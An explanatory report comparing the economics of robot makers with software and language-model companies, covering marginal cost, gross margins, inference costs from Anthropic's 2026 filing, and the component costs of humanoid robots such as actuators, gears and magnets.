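# Why robots do not scale like software: hardware costs, manufacturing and margins in embodied AI

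## The claim and the accounting needed to test it

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that acts through a physical machine, such as a humanoid, a four-legged robot, a robot arm or a driverless car. The claim that robots do not scale like software means that a software company can add revenue much faster than it adds costs, but a robot company cannot. The software company can supply each new customer with another copy of a program it already owns, at almost no cost, whereas the robot company has to build another machine, deliver it and keep it working. Makers of embodied AI borrow heavily from language models, the systems that read and write text, and many investors expect the two industries to grow alike.

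In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that another copy of a program has zero marginal cost, and that software can go from one computer to thousands without much of a supply chain "if the machines already exist". A robotics company has to build the machines first. Brooks's example of slow hardware is Waymo, the driverless-taxi company. Brooks rode in a forerunner of its cars in 2012, and in 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny number compared with the cars already in the city. Slow adoption is a separate problem from expensive units, and this history is limited evidence about cost because much of the delay went into making the driving work at all, and Brooks reckons that software itself typically needs 20 years or more to spread.

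The difference between robots and software is also a matter of degree. Each answer from a language model costs something because the computers it runs on must be bought and powered. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) rejects the idea that AI has zero marginal cost, and models the cost of an AI system as a training cost spread over all deployments plus an operating cost for each one. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) likewise makes the cheap copying of a trained system conditional on a sufficient computing budget, and it leaves the cost of robot bodies out of its estimate. Some robot makers report gross margins near 60 percent, so their revenue is well above their production costs.

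### Model scaling and business scaling

People in the field use "scaling" to mean two different things, and often switch between them when arguing about robots. Model scaling means improving a model's performance by adding data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Business scaling means growing revenue faster than costs. The claim that robots do not scale like software is about business scaling.

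A good deal of evidence supports model scaling. In language models, prediction error falls along a power law, a curve on which each tenfold increase in data or computing cuts the reducible error by about the same proportion. *Physical AI* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites a meta-analysis of 327 papers in which robot performance generally followed power laws too. *RoboJEPA* (2026) tests scaling in robot world models, which predict what will happen next around the robot. It fitted several candidate curves to models of 22 million to 2 billion parameters and kept the one that best predicted the error of models with 4 and 8 billion. Because the larger models were used to choose the curve, they are not a fully independent test of it. Lower prediction error also does not guarantee that a robot finishes more tasks, and *Physical AI* finds no dependable link between the two so far. SemiAnalysis'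 *Where Does a Robot Think* calls it "genuinely an open question" whether scaling will pay off in robotics as it did in language.

Even if model scaling pays off, a robot company still has to build its fleet, because a software update can reach only robots that exist. In *Robots*, a paper for the investment firm Activant, Nayler and Vickery (2026) tie the $39 billion valuation of the humanoid maker Figure to whether robotic intelligence can scale as language models did. They then calculate how much the business would have to scale. At 15 times revenue, the valuation requires about $2.6 billion of revenue a year. If each robot rents for $1,000 a month, Figure would need about 215,000 robots in continuous paid work. Its factory had reached one robot an hour, or about 8,760 a year, and would need more than 24 years to build that many at that pace. This isn't a forecast, because the pace is rising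 and a more capable robot could rent for more.

Scaling a model costs more in robotics because much of the data has to come from people operating machines. For DROID, a public dataset that *Physical AI* describes, 50 collectors at 13 institutions spent a year gathering 76,000 recorded robot movements. Collecting data this way raises what a robot company spends before its first sale, but doesn't change the cost of building each additional robot.

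### The accounting terms

Testing the claim requires separating the cost of creating a product from the cost of supplying it. The table defines the terms used to do this. Several of the examples use a hypothetical robot arm priced at $5,000.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Cost that does not depend on how many units a company sells | The money a company spends designing a robot or training a model |
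| Marginal cost | The extra cost of supplying one more unit or serving one more user | Parts, labour and delivery for the 1,001st arm |
| Bill of materials (BOM) | The list of a robot's purchased parts and their total cost, before assembly and overhead | Motors, gearboxes, sensors and a computer for $3,000 |
| Cost of sales | The accounting cost of what the company sold | The same $3,000 of parts plus $800 of factory labour and overhead |
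| Gross margin | Revenue minus cost of sales, as a share of revenue | $5,000 less $3,800 leaves $1,200, or 24 percent |
| Operating margin | Profit after research, selling and administration as well, as a share of revenue | A further $700 per arm for those expenses leaves $500, or 10 percent |
| Depreciation | The purchase cost of a machine spread over its useful life | $4,000 a year for a $20,000 robot that lasts five years |

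The invented arm is close to a real one. Sacra's interview *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots* puts the gross margin on Anvil's $5,000 arm at around 20 to 30 percent, so its cost of sales is about $3,500 to $4,000.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) compares an income statement to a set of stairs. Revenue is at the top, and each step down deducts another kind of cost. The sample company in the commission's *Income Statement Building Blocks* has revenue of $835,000 and a cost of goods sold of $250,000, so its gross profit is $585,000 and its gross margin is 70 percent. After $210,000 in operating expenses, its operating profit is $375,000 and its operating margin is 45 percent. If the company had instead spent $600,000 on operating expenses such as research and selling, its gross margin would still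 have been 70 percent, but it would have made an operating loss.

Published estimates of robot costs often stop at the BOM, but an arm with a $3,000 BOM costs more than $3,000 to make. Cost of sales also differs from marginal cost, because it includes factory overhead that the company would pay whether or not it built one more arm. Companies seldom publish their marginal costs, so outsiders usually have to work from the gross margin. The SEC's guide deducts depreciation after gross profit, but a company that rents out robots, or that answers questions on its own computers, commonly includes depreciation on those machines in its cost of sales. This choice affects the gross margin but not the operating margin.

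### Average cost and what growth does to it

Let *F* be the fixed cost, *n* the number of units and *c* the marginal cost. The average cost of a unit is

*AC*(*n*) = *F*/*n* + *c*

Doubling *n* halves *F*/*n* and does nothing to *c*. As sales grow, the average cost sinks towards *c* and never goes below it. At a price *p*, each sale leaves *p* − *c* to pay for the fixed cost. As a share of the price, this is the gross margin:

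gross margin = (*p* − *c*)/*p* = 1 − *c*/*p*

A company that sells a thousand times as many units at the same price, *p*, and marginal cost, *c*, has the same gross margin, 1 − *c*/*p*. Once the fixed cost, *F*, is also subtracted, profit as a share of revenue is 1 − *c*/*p* − *F*/(*np*), which rises towards the gross margin as the number of units, *n*, grows. Growth alone therefore cannot raise that share above the gross margin. Gross margins are also comparable between businesses that sell different things, such as robots and monthly subscriptions, because *c*/*p* is a pure ratio.

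Suppose a software product and a robot each cost $100 million to develop. Each copy of the software costs $5 to supply and sells for $50, while each robot costs $20,000 to supply and sells for $30,000.

| Units sold | Fixed cost per unit | Average cost, software | Average cost, robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $100,005 | $120,000 |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $1,005 | $21,000 |
| 10 million | $10 | $15 | $20,010 |

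At a thousand units, the two businesses look similar. Development accounts for most of the cost of both, and the average robot costs only about a fifth more than the average copy of the software. At ten million units, the average robot costs about 1,300 times as much as the average copy. By then the software company has spent $150 million in total, and the robot company a little over $200 billion. Their gross margins are the same at both volumes, at 90 percent and 33 percent respectively.

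The example weakens at least the cruder versions of the claim, because it shows that a robot maker can pay for its research without a software margin. Each software sale contributes $45 towards the $100 million development cost, so the company needs about 2.2 million customers to recover it. Each robot sale contributes $10,000, so 10,000 sales are enough. However, building those robots costs $200 million, twice the development cost, and the maker has to pay for parts and labour before it has a robot to deliver.

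Holding *c* constant is a simplification, because robot makers expect it to fall with volume. At the same price, a drop in *c* from $20,000 to $10,000 would raise the robot's gross margin from 33 to 67 percent. *Humanoid robots*, by the consultancy McKinsey, lists "radical cost reduction" among four conditions for large-scale deployment, along with safety, uptime and dexterity.

### Why another copy of software costs so little

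*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) explains the pattern with the idea of a nonrival good, such as a design, a formula or a piece of software, which any number of people can use at once. A lorry is a rival good because one person's use of it shuts out another's. Romer argues that once a firm has paid to create a set of instructions, it can reuse them at no additional cost, so developing them is a fixed cost. He contrasts a design with a person's ability to add, which cannot be in two places at once and costs as much to teach to the second person as to the first. An early version of the paper used the words "disembodied" and "embodied" for this difference.

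In Romer's example, a disk-drive maker spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a design, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers to make 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. A robot company is in the same position because its control software is nonrival, while its motors, assembly line and technicians are rival. A factory is a fixed cost only up to its capacity. Beyond that, a growing company has to buy another one, so the cost of factories behaves more like part of *c*.

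Romer notes that if the firm sold its drives at marginal cost, revenue would cover wages and interest on the capital but leave nothing for the design. Any business with a large *F* has to charge more than *c* to survive. How much more it can charge differs between software and hardware. Shapiro and Varian, in *Information Rules* (1998), describe information as "costly to produce but cheap to reproduce", like a film that costs $100 million to make and a few cents to copy onto videotape. Adding 10 or 20 percent to a unit cost of zero makes no sense, so sellers of information set prices according to what it is worth to the buyer. They also have a lot of room to cut prices. If a rival forces the price of the software down by half, to $25, its gross margin falls from 90 to 80 percent. With the same percentage cut, the robot's maker loses $5,000 on every sale.

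Some physical products, unlike the robot in the example, have very low marginal costs. Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* (2001), observes that zero marginal cost is rare among physical goods because nearly every production process runs into capacity limits, but he counts computer chips among the exceptions. A chip factory can cost several billion dollars, while one more chip can cost only a few dollars to make. A physical product therefore doesn't necessarily have thin margins. Its margin depends on the ratio of *c* to *p*, which has to be measured.

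To compare robots with language models, we therefore need to know how large *c* is for each, how fast it falls, and how much cash a company must spend before revenue arrives. Profit figures don't show this cash need, since a company can report a profit while its bank balance shrinks, which is why the SEC's guide treats the cash flow statement separately from the income statement. A maker that spends $20,000 on a robot and rents it out at $1,000 a month needs 20 months to recover its money, not counting repairs. The faster its fleet grows, the more robots it has that haven't yet earned back what they cost.

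## What it costs to serve one more user of a language model

For a language model, the marginal cost *c* is mostly the cost of inference, or running the trained model to produce an answer. Companies measure inference in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word, and software developers usually pay by the token.

### From prompt to answer

Suppose a user pastes in a 1,500-word article and asks for a summary. The software splits the text into about 2,000 tokens, and the chips process them together because the whole prompt is available from the start. The chips keep the intermediate results in a memory cache so they don't have to process the article again for every word of the answer.

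The model then writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For each new token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory. Fetching usually takes much longer than the arithmetic that follows, so a server working for a single user spends most of its time waiting for data. To use that time, the server batches requests from many users. It fetches the parameters once and uses them to produce the next token of every answer in the batch.

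A hypothetical model has 100 gigabytes of parameters and runs on a server that can read 10,000 gigabytes a second. Each pass through the parameters takes a hundredth of a second and produces one token per user, so a lone user gets 100 tokens a second. If 50 users share each pass, the server produces nearly 5,000 tokens a second for about the same hourly cost. A 51st user adds little to that cost beyond some electricity.

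A batch can't grow without limit because every user's cache takes up memory, and once the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, each extra user slows down the others. Long requests fill a server sooner than short ones. An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug, may keep hundreds of pages in its cache and take up as much room as dozens of short chats. When the server is full, the company has to make users wait or start another server, whose first user costs as much as the first user on the old one did.

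### Spare capacity and new capacity

A large company runs so many servers that one more hardly changes its costs, but it must commit to capacity in bulk, long before it knows how many users will come. The best evidence on what this costs is in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) write in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the company usually reserves its computing between a year and a year and a half before using it, and can do little to change its spending in the meantime. They compare it to an airline that leases aircraft and starts paying when the planes arrive, whether or not it fills the seats. One more passenger costs the airline very little until the plane is full.

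Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its computing costs in one quarter of 2026 and more slowly in another. The table combines figures from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and from Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, which covers the amended filing of November.

| Quarter | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.51 |
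| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

Anthropic's computing costs rose by about 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by about 80 cents from the second to the third. Strauss and O'Reilly attribute much of the change to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, which cost far more than capacity under the company's long-term contracts. A company can end up paying such a premium when demand outgrows the capacity it has reserved. These ratios are only a rough guide to marginal cost because the computing figures include training new models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO*.

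Demand also varies over the day, so a company with enough servers for its busiest hour has spare servers at other times. Sacra notes that Anthropic charges less for work that doesn't need an immediate response. This work can wait for a quieter hour and use the spare servers.

### The cost of a million tokens

The cost of a token depends on what the machine costs to run and how many tokens it produces:

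cost per million tokens = machine cost per hour × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600)

If the hypothetical server above costs $20 an hour, serving one user at 100 tokens a second costs about $56 per million tokens. Serving 50 users at a combined 5,000 tokens a second costs about $1.11 per million.

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for its own servers, though they are now mainly of historical interest. It put the cost of an eight-chip server at $16 an hour, and a server generating answers produced about 14,800 tokens a second. The formula gives about 30 cents per million tokens generated. DeepSeek's figures implied a gross margin of roughly 85 percent, but this was a theoretical margin that assumed every user paid the full price of the company's most expensive model, when many were using a free app.

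For the leading models of 2026, the inputs are harder to find. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic discloses neither the number of tokens it processes nor its cost per token, so an outsider has to work backwards from revenue. Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's inference revenue at more than $60 million per megawatt of computing capacity and its gross margin on inference at 85 percent, according to 许, in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. If the revenue figure is a yearly one, the calculation runs as follows:

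1. At a gross margin of 85 percent, serving costs are 15 percent of revenue. That makes $9 million per megawatt a year, or about $1,027 an hour.
2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model costs customers $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million tokens written. If the model reads nine tokens for each one it writes, the average price is $5.60 per million.
3. Revenue of $60 million a year is about $6,850 an hour. At $5.60 per million, a megawatt must be processing about 1.2 billion tokens an hour, or 340,000 a second.
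4. The formula then gives $1,027 × 1,000,000 / (340,000 × 3,600), or about 84 cents per million tokens.

This result restates the 85 percent margin in cents and can't be used to check it, because the number of tokens comes from the price. Customers also pay less for cached text, so the real number of tokens is probably higher and the cost of each one lower.

A recent contract provides a rough check on the machine cost. In the same discussion, SemiAnalysis values Anthropic's agreement with Nscale, a data-centre company, at about $100 billion per gigawatt, or $100 million per megawatt. Spread over ten years, that would be $10 million per megawatt a year, or 93 cents per million tokens. Over five years, it would be $20 million per megawatt a year, or $1.87 per million tokens.

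### A month of light and heavy use

A light user might ask ten questions a day. If the model reads 1,500 tokens and writes 500 each time, it handles 600,000 tokens a month. Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet 5.5 model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so a developer would pay $2.40 a month. If serving costs are again 15 percent of the price, this user costs Anthropic about 36 cents a month.

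Heavy users run agents. In an experiment that Sacra describes, about 950 Claude agents searched biological datasets for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens, or about 10,500 tokens per agent per hour. A person who kept ten such agents running day and night would use about 76 million tokens a month. Coding agents can use far more because they repeatedly read large files, run tests and check their own work, so the last row of the table assumes ten times as many tokens.

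| Type of use | Tokens a month | Price at token rates | Estimated cost of serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten short questions a day | 0.6 million | $2.40 | $0.36 |
| Ten agents running continuously | 76 million | $420 | $64 |
| Ten agents using ten times as many tokens | 760 million | $4,200 | $640 |

These are estimates for invented users, and the 15 percent share may vary by model. But costs differ so much between these users that "the marginal cost of a user" means little without saying what the user does. Anthropic's basic subscription costs $20 a month, and its larger plans cost $100 or $200. The light user is very profitable at $20, while the heaviest would cost more than three times the price of the top plan. Subscriptions therefore have usage limits, and customers who want more usage have to pay for it.

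Even the heaviest user in the table doesn't need their own machine. The hypothetical robot in the previous section cost its maker $20,000 to supply, which would pay to serve that user for 31 months, or about 55,000 light users for one month.

### Gross margins of language-model companies

Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). That is a gross margin of about 85 percent, the same as SemiAnalysis's figure. The serving cost was 135 percent higher than a year earlier, so it must have been about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in that period was $1.16 billion, so the margin was about 12 percent.

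Anthropic added $15.1 billion of revenue and about $1.4 billion of serving costs, or 9 cents for each new dollar of revenue. SemiAnalysis likewise puts the gross margin on additional revenue at close to 90 percent. The 9-cent figure is the closest we have to a measured marginal cost for a leading language model, although it also reflects cheaper computing and new products over the year.

The 85 percent margin excludes the cost of training. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for all computing in the half-year. If Anthropic had charged all of it against revenue, the margin would have been 45 percent. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, which is more than that total. Subtracting Sacra's third-quarter figure from its nine-month figure also gives $8.945 billion for the first half, so the lower number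 is safer to use for all computing.

Companies can count the cost of serving free users as a cost of sales or as marketing. Kahn's description, the cost of tokens served to customers, fits either treatment. If Anthropic leaves free use out of its cost of sales, 85 percent is the margin on paying customers only. The margin on serving all users would then be lower, but still at least 45 percent as long as the computing total includes free use.

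Gross margin depends heavily on which computing costs are counted. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) inferred from computing data that Anthropic's gross margin for the second quarter was heading for about 44 percent. That is close to the half-year margin after all computing costs and about half the 85 percent margin on inference. Robot makers do not include research in their cost of sales, so the inference margin is the fairer one to compare with the 60 percent that some of them report.

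Anthropic has a high gross margin but is not yet steadily profitable. It made an operating profit of $974 million, or 8 percent of revenue, in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The third-quarter result included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is further from profit on the latest full-year figures. The writer Ed Zitron reported on its audited accounts for 2025, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, so OpenAI lost about $1.60 for each dollar of revenue. The operating loss includes expenses that gross margin leaves out, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's gross margin of 85 percent. About 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of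 revenue went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, so most of that cost was for rented machinery.

OpenAI also serves far more people who pay nothing. Sacra estimates that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. If a billion free users each cost 36 cents a month, serving them would cost $4.3 billion a year, about a third of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The company has begun to test advertising on its free tier, which would cover some of the cost of serving light users. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, expects the consumer business to give OpenAI a different, and possibly better, financial profile than Anthropic's.

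### Why tokens get cheaper while bills grow

The price of using a language model of a given ability has fallen fast. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites two estimates of the yearly fall: tenfold, from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and about thirteenfold, from the research group Epoch AI. A million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost $60 in 2021 and 6 cents in 2024. Companies can cut prices by accepting thinner margins, but that can't explain a thousandfold fall, so most of it must come from lower costs.

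Smaller models account for part of this. Developers can train a small model on a large model's answers, or train it longer on better data, until it matches a large model from a year or two earlier. If the new model has a tenth of the parameters, the server fetches a tenth as much data for each token. Storing each parameter with fewer digits also reduces the amount of data fetched.

Better algorithms also speed up a model without changing its size. In one common method, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. When the predictions are right, the server produces several tokens each time it fetches the large model's parameters. Newer chips fetch data faster and do more arithmetic for the same electricity. All these improvements raise the number of tokens per second in the formula, and their effects multiply. For example, a model five times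 smaller on chips twice as fast can cut the cost by about 90 percent if the new chips cost no more per hour.

SemiAnalysis analysts credit better hardware and software and more capable models for a rise in Anthropic's inference revenue per megawatt from about $16 million to over $60 million in a year. Revenue per megawatt overstates the technical gain if customers also pay more for better answers. Anthropic has passed some of the savings on to customers, and it estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

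Customers' bills have still grown, partly because few customers stay with an old model after its price falls. Azhar (2026) finds in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Customers also give the models longer tasks. A person who once asked for a short piece of code may now ask an agent to fix a whole program, and the agent may call the model hundreds of times.

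Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 percent, so customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. At Anthropic's average margin for the first half of 2025, a customer who spent $1 cost about 88 cents to serve. The same customer now spends $9 and costs about $1.35. On these averages, the cost of serving an existing customer rose by about half even as the cost of each token fell, and Anthropic needs more computing capacity to earn the extra revenue.

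### Depreciation of AI chips

Computing capacity also wears out and becomes obsolete. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), chips and other equipment make up around 80 percent of the cost of a data centre, and most of it lasts for a much shorter time than the building. A $400,000 server, for example, would cost about $9 an hour in depreciation, before electricity, if it ran continuously for five years. If better chips made it uneconomic after three years, depreciation would be about $15 an hour, and each token would cost correspondingly more.

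Falling token prices create a risk that servers will become obsolete early. If a model's price fell tenfold each year, a server that earned $100 an hour from it would earn $10 an hour after one year and $1 after two, which might not cover the electricity bill. Owners can avoid this by using their old chips to run new models that command higher prices. The growth in Anthropic's revenue per megawatt suggests that it has done this so far, although its newer chips account for some of the growth.

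A company that rents its computing still pays for depreciation, because the owner has to recover the cost of the chips through the rent. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that until recently Anthropic mostly bought computing as a service and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and it accounts for these leases more like investments in equipment. Spread evenly over five years, the Broadcom leases cost about $32 billion a year, close to Anthropic's total revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

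These obligations weaken the contrast between language models and robots. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts, of which Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent by value. Kahn points out that many of Anthropic's own customers, by contrast, can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Total commitments in the amended filing were about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. If demand fell, Anthropic would still have to pay for idle machines, just as a robot company would if customers returned its robots.

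Customers can share the chips that run a language model more easily than they can share robots. When a user in Paris closes a chat, the same chips can answer someone in Tokyo a moment later, without anyone having to collect, repair or deliver anything. A robot can't move between cities that quickly. Sharing keeps the marginal cost of a language-model user low, and better models and chips keep reducing it, though not to zero.

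## What the parts of a robot cost

Joints account for about half of the spending on a humanoid's parts. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, from April 2026, estimates each component's share of the bill of materials (BOM). The last column of the table applies those shares to a hypothetical robot with $50,000 of parts.

| Parts | Share of the BOM | In a $50,000 robot |
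|---|---|---|
| Actuators (powered joints) | 40–60 percent | $20,000–30,000 |
| Sensors | 10–20 percent | $5,000–10,000 |
| Computing and control | 10–15 percent | $5,000–7,500 |
| Structure | 5–10 percent | $2,500–5,000 |
| Battery | 5–10 percent | $2,500–5,000 |

These five groups account for 85 to 90 percent of the cost, and wiring, cooling and other small items make up the rest. Hands have no separate row because they consist mostly of actuators and sensors. Analysts define these groups differently. Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026) also puts actuators at 40 to 60 percent, and explains that five sources appear to disagree because they count different parts as belonging to the actuator.

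### Estimates and accounts

McKinsey estimates the bill of materials for a typical humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000, compared with a widely cited long-term target of less than $20,000. Goldman Sachs published the same range in 2024 as an estimate of manufacturing cost, but Gonzales warns against applying that estimate to 2026 in *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?* (2026). The range is too high for the cheapest robots now on sale. Gonzales lists walking humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree priced at $4,900, $13,500 and $29,900.

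Unitree can sell at these prices without losing money on each robot. According to its share prospectus, *招股说明书* (2026), the 5,215 humanoids it sold in 2025 had a cost of sales of 319.6 million yuan, or about 61,000 yuan each (roughly $8,800 at 7 yuan to the dollar). Materials made up 82 percent of the cost of all Unitree's products. If the same share holds for humanoids, the parts for each one cost a little over $7,000.

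Most other figures are outside estimates and depend heavily on where the parts come from. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) put the cost of one humanoid in high-income countries at around $200,000 in 2024. For 2025, the bank estimated a BOM of about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000, or 2.8 times as much, without them, according to the investment newsletter *Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026). Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) estimates that trade restrictions can make critical components two to three times as expensive.

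The parts for the second generation of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, cost about $55,000, according to an estimate reported in *Understanding the Costs Behind Tesla's Humanoid Robot Optimus* (Miller, 2026). Tesla's target is $20,000, but analysts quoted in *Tesla can't make Optimus robot US$20,000 without China, humanoid experts say* (Sun) doubt that the company can reach it without Chinese suppliers.

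In TMTPost's *2026年，人形机器人关键零部件成本降了多少？*, the marketing director of a company that makes wheeled robot bases estimates that a wheeled humanoid capable of useful work costs about 150,000 yuan ($21,000). That includes 50,000 yuan for the base, 60,000 for the arms and 20,000 for the hands.

Roland Berger gives the lowest totals for complete robots, but they are projections for 2035. The parts for an advanced robot, 165 to 180 centimetres tall, would cost $11,000, including $4,000 for actuators. The parts for an entry-level robot, 120 to 140 centimetres tall, would cost $3,900, including $1,265 for actuators. The consultancy says the cost of actuators and other critical systems has to fall by 50 to 90 percent before robots are ready for large-scale commercial use.

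| Robot | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average Unitree humanoid, 2025 | $8,800 | Company accounts, including labour and overhead |
| Working wheeled humanoid, 2026 | $21,000 | Supplier's estimate for the whole robot |
| Typical humanoid, McKinsey | $30,000–150,000 | Estimate of the BOM |
| Humanoid with Chinese parts, 2025 | $46,000 | Morgan Stanley's estimate of the BOM |
| Humanoid without Chinese parts, 2025 | $130,000 | Morgan Stanley's estimate of the BOM |
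| Optimus, second generation | $55,000 | Outside estimate of the BOM |
| Entry-level humanoid, 2035 | $3,900 | Roland Berger's projection |
| Advanced humanoid, 2035 | $11,000 | Roland Berger's projection |

Only the first row comes from accounts. Its figure is much lower than any of the estimates for current robots, partly because many of Unitree's humanoids are smaller than a person. Outsiders may also be overestimating the cost of parts that a Chinese company makes itself or buys from local suppliers.

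### How an actuator works

An actuator contains a motor, a gearbox or screw, sensors and drive electronics. Current in the motor's copper coils creates a magnetic field that pushes against permanent magnets and turns the shaft. Small motors spin fast but have little torque, or twisting force, while a robot's joint needs to turn slowly with high torque. Holding a 5-kilogram box 60 centimetres from the shoulder takes about 30 newton-metres of torque, not counting the weight of the arm.

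The gearbox trades speed for torque. If a motor delivers 1 newton-metre at 3,000 turns a minute, a 100:1 gearbox turns the joint 30 times a minute with up to 100 newton-metres, or perhaps 75 after friction. Sensors called encoders measure the angle of the motor, and often of the joint, while the electronics adjust the current. A humanoid's control system has to coordinate 20 to 40 of these actuators, often a thousand or more times a second.

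An arm magnifies small errors in its joints. If the shoulder is off by a tenth of a degree, a hand 70 centimetres away misses its target by 1.2 millimetres, and errors in the elbow and wrist can add to that. Ordinary gears need a little space between their teeth, called backlash, which lets the joint move slightly while the motor stands still.

A strain-wave gear has almost no backlash. Its main parts are a rigid ring with teeth on the inside, a thin steel cup with teeth on the outside, and an oval plug that fits inside the cup. The plug stretches the cup so that its teeth mesh with the ring at two opposite points. As the motor turns the plug, those points travel around the ring. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each full turn of the plug moves the cup back by two teeth, or a hundredth of a turn:

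gear ratio = teeth on the cup / (teeth on the ring − teeth on the cup) = 200/2 = 100

A single compact stage therefore gives a reduction of 100:1. But the thin cup has to bend twice on every turn of the motor, millions of times over its life, without cracking. The manufacturer has to cut very fine teeth, control the quality of the steel and measure the result closely. McKinsey describes production as capital-intensive because it requires special tooling, measuring equipment and long qualification periods, so the few established suppliers can't expand quickly. Humanoid.guide still finds that prices collapsed as Chinese companies entered a market that Japanese ones had dominated.

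Some joints, such as knees and ankles, may use a screw instead of a gearbox. The motor turns the screw, which moves a rod in or out to bend or straighten the joint. If the screw advances 5 millimetres per turn, a motor with 2 newton-metres of torque can push with about 2,000 newtons after friction, enough to lift 200 kilograms. In a planetary roller screw, several small threaded rollers sit between the central screw and the nut and spread this load across many points of contact.

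The rollers share the load evenly only if all the threads match closely. Manufacturers usually grind the threads after hardening the steel, and the thread inside the nut is especially hard to grind because the wheel has to fit into a narrow hole. Humanoid.guide traces the shortage of roller screws to a single manufacturing operation and argues that whoever controls the capacity for that operation controls the supply of robot legs. Ball screws, which use balls instead of rollers, are easier to buy because many other machines need them.

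### Magnets

Strong, light motors also depend on magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. According to McKinsey, China controls about 69 percent of rare-earth mining and 90 percent of magnet processing and refining. Changes to its export licensing have disrupted the market, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that magnet supply affected production of the company's Optimus robot. Morgan Stanley, as reported by Wccftech, puts lead times for new factories at up to 20 years.

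A magnet shortage can stop a robot maker from finishing an actuator, even if magnets are cheap. Larger orders don't solve this in the short run and may make it worse by raising demand. Motors are less of a bottleneck because electric-car makers already buy similar ones in huge numbers.

### Joints and hands

Dividing the cost of actuators by the number of joints gives a rough cost per joint. For a robot with 30 joints, McKinsey's estimate of actuators' share of the bill of materials (BOM) implies $400 to $600 per joint at the bottom of its BOM range and $2,000 to $3,000 at the top. The supplier's estimate in TMTPost falls between these, at 60,000 yuan for a pair of arms with six or seven joints per arm, or about $600 to $700 per joint including the arm's structure. For Roland Berger's advanced robot of 2035, the cost is about $130 per joint.

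If *B* is the cost of everything except the joints, *a* is the cost of one joint and *n* is the number of joints, then

BOM = *B* + *an*

Full-size humanoids usually have 28 to 44 joints, according to Humanoid.guide. With *B* at $15,000 and *a* at $500, the parts cost $29,000 for 28 joints and $37,000 for 44. The real increase is probably steeper than in the formula. An extra motor in the wrist adds weight that the elbow and shoulder have to lift, so those joints need stronger motors, and the robot may need a bigger battery.

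Hands contain many joints in a small space. Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its third-generation hands. Each hand actuator is weaker than one in the leg, but its motor must be tiny and still powerful enough to grip. Humanoid.guide reports that hand makers depend on motors without iron cores, which only a few companies can supply. Many designers move the motors into the forearm and connect them to the fingers with cords that act as tendons. This leaves more room in the hand, but the cords can stretch.

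Touch sensing adds further cost. Roland Berger estimates that a hand needs more than 100 sensors to match human touch, and their signals have to pass through joints that bend constantly. A simple gripper avoids most of this expense but can't turn a key or shift its hold on a tool.

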